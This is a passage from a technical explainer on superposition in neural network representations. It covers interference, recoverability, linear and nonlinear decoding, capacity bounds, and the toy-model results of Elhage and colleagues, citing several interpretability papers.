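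The fifteen planes have no volume, so a random point almost never lies on any of them. Together, though, they span all three dimensions. Their union is not a subspace, because the sum of a vector from one plane and a vector from another usually lies on none of the planes.

In three dimensions, the planes spanned by two pairs of feature directions cross in a line even if the pairs have no direction in common. Either pair can produce a vector on that line, so sparsity alone doesn't determine which pair is active. To rule this out for all vectors with two active features, every set of four feature directions would have to be linearly independent, which requires at least four dimensions. If feature values can't be negative, each pair can produce only vectors in the wedge between its two directions, which removes some of the ambiguity.

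Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise superposition as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. In realistic dimensions the number of pieces is therefore enormous. With 50,000 features and four of them active, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ patterns. Even this many subspaces don't come close to every point, so the claim still has content. If the 50,000 directions are random and the layer has 4,096 dimensions, the best four directions account for only about 2% of the squared length of a randomly chosen vector. A layer whose tokens were mostly sums of four features would therefore look very different from random data.

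A token with a nonzero residual $\xi$ lies near its subspace but usually not on it, so the subspace picture is informative only if $\xi$ is small compared with $h$.

The term "low-dimensional" can therefore refer to quite different things.

| Object | Dimensions with six features, two active | Dimensions with 50,000 features, four active, $d = 4096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace of one feature | 1 | 1 |
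| Subspace of one token | 2 | 4 |
| Span of all tokens | 3 | up to 4,096 |

Some features may need a plane or more, as the weekdays seem to. The joint model predicts that one token's subspace is small, but the span of all tokens need not be. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, measures the span, so finding that a layer's tokens vary in all 4,096 dimensions does not conflict with sparse sums.

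Published summaries sometimes mix these meanings. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the linear representation hypothesis in one place as a claim about one-dimensional features and in another as a claim that token representations lie in low-dimensional subspaces. The second claim also requires sparsity. They conclude from earlier experiments that tokens lie on a union of possibly many such subspaces, which matches the derivation above. The model they then analyse, a mixture of noisy low-rank Gaussians, is more restrictive because they assume the subspaces are perpendicular.

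### Overlap and recovery

"More features than dimensions" is a loose definition, because it doesn't settle when a layer represents a feature. One could assign a direction to each of a million features and find that no method can read most of them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, make the definition precise. For them, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

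1. **Interference:** every feature in the set has a direction $w_i$ whose inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set is not zero.
2. **Recoverability:** a single decoder, meaning any function that takes $h$ and returns an estimate $\hat f_i$ of each feature, recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

They measure recovery by the coefficient of determination,

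$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)},$$

and require it to be at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Perfect recovery gives 1, and a decoder that always returns the feature's average value gives 0. If a linear decoder can reach the threshold for a feature, that feature is in linear superposition. (A linear decoder may add a constant to each reading.) If some decoder can reach it but no linear decoder can, the feature is in nonlinear superposition.

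Neither condition depends on the number of features. Shi and colleagues note that a set with no more features than dimensions can satisfy both, such as two overlapping but readable features in a plane. They account for the number of features with a separate measure, the packing degree, which is the largest number of features in superposition that one decoder can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions.

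### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of nonlinear superposition. Two independent features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension, and the two features' directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder uses the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It estimates the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

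| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Decoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |

The decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel out and the result looks like an empty input. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$. The variance of a feature that is 1 with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so

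$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 0.89 if each feature is active on 10% of inputs and 0.99 if each is active on 1%, so the scheme works better when features are rarer.

Now suppose the decoder has to be linear. The best achievable $R^2$ is then the squared correlation between the feature and $h$. The covariance of $f_1$ and $h$ is $p(1-p)$, and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, which gives

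$$R_1^2 = \frac{\big(p(1-p)\big)^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12,$$

and the same for $f_2$. Here $p$ drops out, so making the features rarer doesn't help. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$. For $p = 0.01$, it returns 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, although the right answers are 1 and 0. A ReLU can remove the negative reading, and a linear function can't.

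The definition does not require sparsity, but sparsity matters because it lets very simple decoders succeed. If the directions are 1 and 2 instead, so that $h = f_1 + 2f_2$, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a decoder that knows this can recover both features perfectly at any $p$. But its estimate of $f_1$ has to go up, down and up again as $h$ increases, which a single ReLU can't do. With more features, the numbers also grow quickly, and a small residual would cause errors in the decoded features.

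### What a low $R^2$ means

The value of 1/2 is an example of a general rule. If the features are uncorrelated, the $R^2$ values of the best linear decoder add up to at most $d$, whatever the directions are. This is because, once every feature is rescaled to a variance of 1, the best linear estimate is a projection of the feature values onto a subspace with at most $d$ dimensions. Each $R_i^2$ is a diagonal entry of the projection matrix, and these entries add up to the dimension of the subspace.

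For 50,000 uncorrelated features in 4,096 dimensions, the average $R^2$ is therefore at most 0.08. An $R^2$ this low is compatible with the "Paris" example, in which a plain inner product gave 3.101 for "French" when the true value was 3.0. $R^2$ compares the squared error with the feature's variance, and a feature that is almost always zero has a tiny variance. If "French" had the value 3 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its variance would be about 0.0009. An error of 0.1 on every token has a square of 0.01, about eleven times the variance, so the $R^2$ would be far below zero even though a reading of 3.1 would be easy to tell from one of 0.1.

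Garg and colleagues use the other criterion, since their definition of linear accessibility requires only that the error on each text stay below a fixed bound. A layer can meet this criterion for many more features than it has dimensions and still fail the criterion for linear superposition on most of them. Researchers who disagree about whether a layer's features are "linearly readable" may therefore be using different criteria.

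Correlated features are an exception to the rule. Prieto and colleagues showed this with a small network that compresses a list of words into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. Each list records which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. A linear decoder recovered the words for the twelve months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although none of their directions were perpendicular. This worked because the months occur in regular patterns. January appears with February and December more often than with August, for example, so a few combinations capture most of the variation. Overlap can then help. "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct because the two words often occur together.

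Most words were harder to read. In a version of the network with 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition, and the other 5,405 were in neither group. The threshold is lenient and the network is not a language model, so these proportions don't apply to language models. But the experiment shows that both kinds of superposition can occur in the same layer, and that neither requires near-perpendicular directions when features are correlated.

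### One claim without the other

The definition of superposition by Prieto and colleagues assumes the weighted sum, so superposition requires a linear representation, but a representation can be linear without superposition. For example, a layer with 100 dimensions can represent 100 features linearly and without interference by giving them perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues saw a network avoid superposition in this way when they trained it to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. Anthropic later drew a related distinction, dividing the older idea of distributed representations into "composition" and "superposition".

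Researchers often cite polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns them into roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. An input with only the first feature now gives both neurons the value 0.71, and an input with only the second gives them −0.71 and 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so an inner product with each one recovers its feature exactly. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions for this reason, since a rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the inner products between directions.

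The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The other two are features that are represented nonlinearly and compositional representations that don't consist of features. The inference holds only from superposition to polysemanticity, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each one.

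Superposition can also make a linear probe fail, depending on the kind of probe. With the features at $+1$ and $-1$, a probe that estimates a feature's value can reach an $R^2$ of at most 1/2, but a probe that only classifies whether the feature is active can do much better. The rule "the first feature is active if $h$ is above 0.5" is a linear classifier, and it fails only when both features are active, which is also the only case where the ReLU decoder fails.

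In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish several meanings of "linearly represented" for features that are either present or absent. A feature is weakly linearly represented if some flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. It is $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if an inner product plus a constant comes within $\varepsilon$ of the feature's value on every input. They also describe a version in which a ReLU follows the inner product and only the average error has to be small. If the two features at $+1$ and $-1$ never occur together, they are weakly linearly represented, and the ReLU version recovers their values exactly. Without the ReLU, an inner product plus a constant is off by at least 0.25 on some input.

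So a low score on a value-estimating probe doesn't show that a feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues warn. A good classifier score also doesn't guarantee that the next layer can combine the feature with another. Hänni and colleagues prove that there can be a flat boundary for each of two features but none that separates inputs with both features from the rest, even after another feed-forward layer, because the groups on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. If the features are $\varepsilon$-linearly represented with a small enough $\varepsilon$, two neurons are enough to make the combination readable. This stricter property is therefore more relevant to whether the next layer can compute with a feature.

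## How many features can a fixed number of dimensions hold?

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The number of these directions that can serve as features depends on how many features are active at once and how the model reads them.

### How small can the overlaps be?

Take $m$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $m > d$. Some of them must overlap, and the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap:

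$$\max_{i\neq j}|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

Shi and colleagues derive this bound from an average. The inner products form an $m \times m$ table. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to $m$. The diagonal sum also equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Because the space has $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all $d$ eigenvalues equal $m/d$, giving a minimum of $m^2/d$. The diagonal entries contribute $m$ to this sum of squares, so the other $m(m-1)$ entries contribute at least $m^2/d - m$. Their average square is therefore at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, and the largest square must be at least as large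 as the average.

The three colour directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet the bound exactly. The formula gives 0.5, and every pair has an inner product of −0.5. The six icosahedron directions in three dimensions also meet their bound, which is about 0.45. In both cases all pairs overlap equally, so the largest overlap equals the average.

As $m$ grows, the bound levels off at $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.0156 for a million directions and hardly any higher for a trillion, so it is of little use for estimating how many directions fit.

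Random directions give a better estimate. Garg and colleagues use a standard result: if every entry of two directions is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with a random sign, the probability that they overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. A set of $m$ directions has fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds this overlap is below $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If $m$ is at most $e^{d\mu^2/4}$, this probability is less than 1, so there must be a set of $m$ directions in which no pair overlaps by more than $\mu$. For $\mu = 0.1$, that guarantees 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and 780 million in 8,192. Doubling $\mu$ has an even larger effect than doubling the dimensions. For $\mu = 0.2$, 4,096 dimensions have room for at least $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions.

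### Recovering features with a nonlinear decoder

Nearly perpendicular directions are only useful if a decoder can tell from a sum which of them went into it. Suppose the decoder knows all $m$ directions and knows that at most $k$ features are active. Classic results in compressed sensing from 2006, which Garg and colleagues restate, show that a number of dimensions of order

$$k\log\frac{m}{k}$$

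is enough to recover every feature value exactly, provided the directions are suitable. The decoder considers all the combinations of feature values that would produce the observed vector and chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

In the earlier example with "cat", "happy" and "question", the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ can be read as "happy" alone, which gives a sum of 1, or as a mix of "cat" and "question", which gives 1.4. The decoder selects "happy" because its sum is smaller, and so correctly treats "question" as absent, even though no linear probe could isolate "question".

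The formula $k\log(m/k)$ is roughly the information needed to specify which features are active. There are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 features out of a million, so specifying one choice takes about 1,470 bits. If each number in the vector has 16 distinguishable values, it carries 4 bits, so the vector needs at least 367 numbers. With unlimited precision, this argument sets no minimum. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) mentions a code that needs only about $k$ numbers because it stores the active values along with their positions in the list of features. But a small error in a stored position would point to a different feature, whereas a small error in a weighted sum changes each reading only slightly.

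Suitable directions are usually required to have the restricted isometry property, which means that the map from feature values to vectors roughly preserves the length of every sparse list of values. Random directions have this property with high probability if there are enough dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that wide angles alone don't guarantee recovery, since the three colour directions are as far apart as possible and equal amounts of them still cancel out. The directions in a trained model may not have the property, so researchers need to check.

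### Reading every sparse input linearly

A neuron in the next layer does not search through combinations of features. It starts by taking an inner product, so the more relevant question may be how many features a layer can hold if a linear probe has to read each one. Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within $\epsilon$ of the true value, for every input with at most $k$ active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that, for a fixed $\epsilon$,

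$$d \text{ of order } k^2\log m \text{ is enough, and } d \text{ of order } \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \text{ is necessary.}$$

The required number of dimensions still grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially many. But doubling the number of active features, $k$, roughly quadruples the required dimensions, whereas in compressed sensing it roughly doubles them.

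The proof that $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough uses random directions, with each feature read along its own direction. If every overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features contribute at most $k \cdot \epsilon/k = \epsilon$ of interference. Putting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ into the formula for random directions gives $d$ of order $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$.

The other half is harder because a feature's probe vector $b_i$ may differ from its representation vector $a_i$. Probes can still work when representation vectors overlap, so showing that some overlap is not enough. Garg and colleagues therefore use the table of inner products $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$, which measures how strongly the probe for feature $i$ responds to feature $j$. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is at most $d$.

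Noga Alon proved that a large table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too low, at least one entry off the diagonal is larger than $\epsilon/k$, and the two features it compares interfere. One interfering pair is not a serious problem, so Garg and colleagues look for more by applying Alon's theorem to every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features. They find that each group contains an interfering pair.

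They then treat the features as points and draw a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem, which gives a minimum number of lines for such a diagram, implies that there are at least $2km$. Some probe must therefore respond by more than $\epsilon/k$ to at least $2k$ other features, and at least $k$ of these responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those $k$ features active makes the probe's reading wrong by more than $\epsilon$, which contradicts the requirement.

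Adding a threshold and a ReLU to each probe does not avoid the quadratic growth in the number of dimensions required. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, even if a probe only has to give higher readings when its feature is on. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't help when the inner product fails to give the higher reading to the input with the feature. In the example of two features at $+1$ and $-1$, the ReLU greatly improved the average accuracy, but the decoder still failed when both features were active, and Garg and colleagues' bound applies to probes that must avoid every such failure.

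### Every input or most inputs

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents each of a million features by a random unit direction, and 100 of the features are active, each with a value of 1. The probe for each feature is that feature's direction.

| Quantity | Approximate formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap of two directions | $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.016 |
| Largest overlap among all pairs | $\sqrt{4\ln m/d}$ | 0.12 |
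| Typical interference in one reading | $\sqrt{k/d}$ | 0.16 |
| Worst-case bound on interference | $k$ × largest overlap | 12 |

The typical interference is much smaller than the bound because the overlaps have different signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt k$ rather than $k$. The bound of 12 is pessimistic even for the worst case, since no single feature has 100 overlaps of 0.12. But if the 100 active features were the ones that overlap most with "French", the reading for "French" would still be about 6 in a text with no French in it.

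A guarantee for every input has to cover such sets, and at this size it is useless. To keep all errors below 0.5, the construction by Garg and colleagues needs overlaps below 0.005, which takes about 2.2 million dimensions. Giving each of the million features its own dimension would take fewer. Their lower bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that $m$ is much larger than $k^3$. They are mainly interested in $k$ around $\log m$, which is about 14 for a million features. For five active features, their construction needs about 5,500 dimensions.

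Most sets of 100 active features cause far less interference than the worst set, but with a million readings, even typical interference produces many false positives. If the interference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.16, about 690 absent features will have readings above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would find nearly all of the 100 active features, along with almost seven times as many false ones.

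Vompa's theorem takes all the readings into account. It fixes a set of $k$ active features first and then draws the directions at random. The active values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1, as long as they don't depend on the directions. Without noise, every one of the $m$ readings is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

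So $d$ of order $k\log m$ is enough, which is linear in $k$, even though the decoder only takes inner products. For 100 active features, an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, it allows 26 active features. The simpler bound, $k$ times the largest overlap, holds for every input but allows only four.

Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 simulated inputs for each combination of settings, using up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions. When failures were rare, their frequency closely matched a bell-curve approximation. The theorem also allows for noise in the vector, but the noise must shrink, though only slowly, as the number of features grows, because each additional reading adds another chance of error.

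Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for on-or-off features that a decoder reads with an inner product, a bias and a ReLU. If the active features are random and the directions are well spread, the decoder can identify up to about $d/\log m$ active features with high probability. If it has to succeed on every set, the limit is about $\sqrt d$. They also calculate this second limit exactly for directions that meet the Welch bound. With a million such directions in 4,096 dimensions, if they exist, the decoder could identify every set of up to 32 active features, slightly more than the 26 that Vompa's formula allows for typical sets of random directions. At this size, arranging the directions better can therefore help as much as giving up the guarantee for every input.

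The weaker guarantee may be enough for a language model, which only needs to do well on the text it processes. But Vompa's theorem assumes that which features are active together is unrelated to how their directions overlap, and training may well violate this assumption. For example, an overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps on familiar combinations but is misleading on unusual ones such as "Christmas in July", which Vompa notes a model may also need to handle. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

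Models might also get around the limits on linear reading. According to Vompa, earlier work proved that transformers can carry out step-by-step decoding methods like those used in compressed sensing. If language models do this across several layers, they could use features that no single probe can read, but we don't know to what extent they do.

### Estimates for real transformers

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions particular models have room for. Guha assumes that a model tolerates about as much overlap between features as between the embeddings of unrelated tokens. He measures the cosine between all pairs of token embeddings in a model and sets the tolerance at the mean plus two standard deviations. For LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the tolerance is 0.0645.

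To find out how many directions fit within that tolerance, Guha used an optimiser to push vectors apart and recorded the largest overlap that remained. The experiments covered up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions. A formula fitted to the results gives about 40 million directions for LLaMA-2 7B, of which the token embeddings and unembeddings would take up about 64,000. Most of the other models with a tolerance below 0.1 have estimates between $10^5$ and $10^{11}$. Guha considers the method meaningless for a second group of models, with tolerances above 0.2, because their embeddings are not close to perpendicular.

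The figure of 40 million is a long extrapolation from 32,000 vectors. Guha gives a simpler formula that fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 7.9% instead of 5.4%. For LLaMA-2 7B, it gives about 2.2 billion. The estimates also depend heavily on the tolerance. In 8,192 dimensions, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore recommends using the numbers to compare models, not as absolute counts.

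A more basic problem is that the formula treats the tolerance as a maximum that no pair exceeds, but a few percent of the embedding pairs will normally exceed the mean plus two standard deviations. Guha's calculation that only about 277 random directions would stay within 0.0645, far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens, therefore doesn't show that training packs directions much better than chance. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a mean overlap of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.016, however many there are. Their mean plus two standard deviations would be about 0.03, less than half the value for the real embeddings.

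Even a correct count would give only the number of directions the geometry allows, not how many the model uses or how many features can be active together. With overlaps of up to 0.0645, the simple worst-case argument guarantees interference below 0.5 only when at most seven features are active.

### Storing features and computing with them

A model also has to compute new features from the ones it holds. For example, it might compute the logical AND of "French" and "rail", a feature that is active only when both are. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, so it can't read exponentially many features one by one.

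Adler and Shavit proved a limit on such computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, which Shi and colleagues summarise. Suppose we want a network to output $M$ different ANDs, and we want to be able to choose the order in which they appear. There are $M!$ possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold about $\log_2(M!)$ bits, which is roughly $M\log_2 M$. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $d$, and a fixed number of bits per weight, holds only about $d^2$ bits. It follows that

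$$M \text{ is at most of order } \frac{d^2}{\log d}.$$

This is about 1.4 million for $d = 4096$, ignoring constants. A layer can store exponentially many features but compute only about as many as it has weights. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit and computes any such list exactly, as long as at most two input features are active.

The limit applies to a network that can be set to produce any list in the family, so a particular list may need much less. Hänni and colleagues designed a single layer that makes every pairwise AND of $m$ features readable at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its features are active. "French and rail" can then be read by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other active pairs also set off some of these neurons, but the error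 is small if few features are active.

If the input features are already in superposition, a width of about $\sqrt m$, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to compute all $m(m-1)/2$ ANDs. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's result, because the list of outputs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to specify it. The $\sqrt m$ result holds only for very large $m$. In the version where each input feature has its own neuron, the required width grows like $(\log m)^8$. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 25 billion for a million features, before any constants.

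These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that training finds them is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to the accidental mixing of some inputs into the target outputs, and found that it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network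 spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all 100 approximately.

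## When does a network learn to put features in superposition?

Elhage and colleagues studied when training produces superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They used artificial data, so they knew what the features were.

### A network that compresses and rebuilds

Each input is a list $x$ of $m$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into $d$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

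$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. Because the same matrix appears in both steps, the network reads each feature along its own direction, and the bias $b$ then adds a constant to each reading. Training minimises the weighted squared error

$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

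Their first experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other fifteen, regardless of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first and the most important last. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results.

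The smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, stored more features on sparser data. It kept only two on dense data. In Elhage and colleagues' figures, at 80% sparsity it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Why the ReLU and the bias matter

Suppose all features are equally important. Apart from a constant factor, the loss of the linear network with the best bias is then

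$$\sum_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. With three features in two dimensions, dropping one feature gives a loss of 1. Giving all three a direction of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, gives a loss of $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. Shortening the directions until their squared length is 2/3 lowers the loss to 1, the same as dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

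The ReLU changes this by setting negative readings to zero. Suppose the three directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. The readings for the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. It makes errors only when features coincide. If two features are active at 1, their readings both drop to 0.5, and if all three are active at 1, all the readings are zero. Sparsity makes these errors rare. When each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, exactly one is active on 24.3% of inputs and two or more on only 2.8%.

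The ReLU removes only negative interference. In a pentagon, each direction has an inner product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours, so an active feature causes false positive readings for both. A negative bias can push these readings below zero. For features that are always 0 or 1, a bias of −0.45 and directions with a squared length of 1.45 would make every reading correct when one feature is active. But the features in the toy model can take any value up to 1, and these settings would turn a value of 0.5 into a reading of only 0.28. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions to compensate. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that the same small negative bias appeared in several later experiments with this kind of network.

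### Sharp transitions

To find out when sharing pays, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features in one dimension. The network can represent only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Let $p = 1-S$ be the probability that a feature is active, and let the second feature be $r$ times as important as the first, with $r$ at most 1. If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is to always output that feature's average, which costs $r$ times the feature's variance:

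$$r\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

If the network uses opposite directions and no bias, it makes errors only when both features are active, and the error on each is then the smaller of the two values. This costs

$$(1+r)\,\frac{p^2}{6}.$$

Sharing gives a lower loss when $p$ is below $4r/(2+5r)$. For equally important features, this threshold is 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%, because sharing also causes errors on the more important feature.

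The losses of the two solutions change smoothly, but the solution with the lower loss switches abruptly where they cross. Elhage and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of activity from 1% to 100%, and trained ten networks for each combination. The trained networks also switched sharply between using the dimension for the first feature alone, for both features, and for the second feature alone, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

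### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many equally important features, the networks formed regular patterns. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at different levels of sparsity. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and an ignored one has length about 0, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of represented features. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature. As sparsity increased, this average stayed at 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly.

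They then calculated the share of a dimension that each feature has:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. For two opposite directions of length 1, this is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Many features clustered at the values that belong to particular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
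|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can fit many of these small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so that a feature interferes only with the others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges spread out on a sphere. They thought the patterns seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

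Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of learned features did not, because each feature is active with a fixed probability. Representing twice as many features therefore also means that twice as many are active at once.

The patterns become less regular when the features differ. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon and varied how often one of them was active. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

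### When features occur together

Unlike the features in these experiments, features of real text are not independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on sets of features that were always active together. If there was room, the networks gave the features in a set perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed the directions close together, and with still less they merged two features $a$ and $b$ into a single direction for $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which lets the ReLU remove the interference.

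Overlap between correlated features can also help, as with "December" and "Christmas". To see when networks use this, Prieto and colleagues first trained them on 12 artificial features with a circular pattern of correlations, in which each feature occurs most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

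Prieto and colleagues also found both strategies in the network that compresses lists of words from Wikipedia. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and so did the months in the raw data when the researchers applied principal component analysis to it. The circle therefore reflects which months people mention together. With 200 dimensions, words also formed clusters by topic or type, such as sports or verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step.

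Weight decay has this effect because using correlations requires smaller weights. If the network reads 10,000 words separately and filters out the interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it represents only the 200 main patterns of variation, the total is 200. The second solution works well only if a few patterns account for most of the variation. Prieto and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments did not find this solution because their artificial correlations were between small sets of features, so a few patterns could not account for most of the variation.

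Both mechanisms can affect the same feature, as with the word "Beatles". The network rebuilt this word very poorly when it was the only one in the list. In real passages, its $R^2$ was above 0.5, and the other words improved the reading in 81% of the passages that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive. The reading depends partly on context, so a good reading doesn't show that the network has stored the word separately.

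Such shapes can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet a linear probe predicted the positions of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network had learned the two coordinates because the task required them. A circle or map in a language model could have either cause, and researchers can't determine which from its shape alone.

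### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

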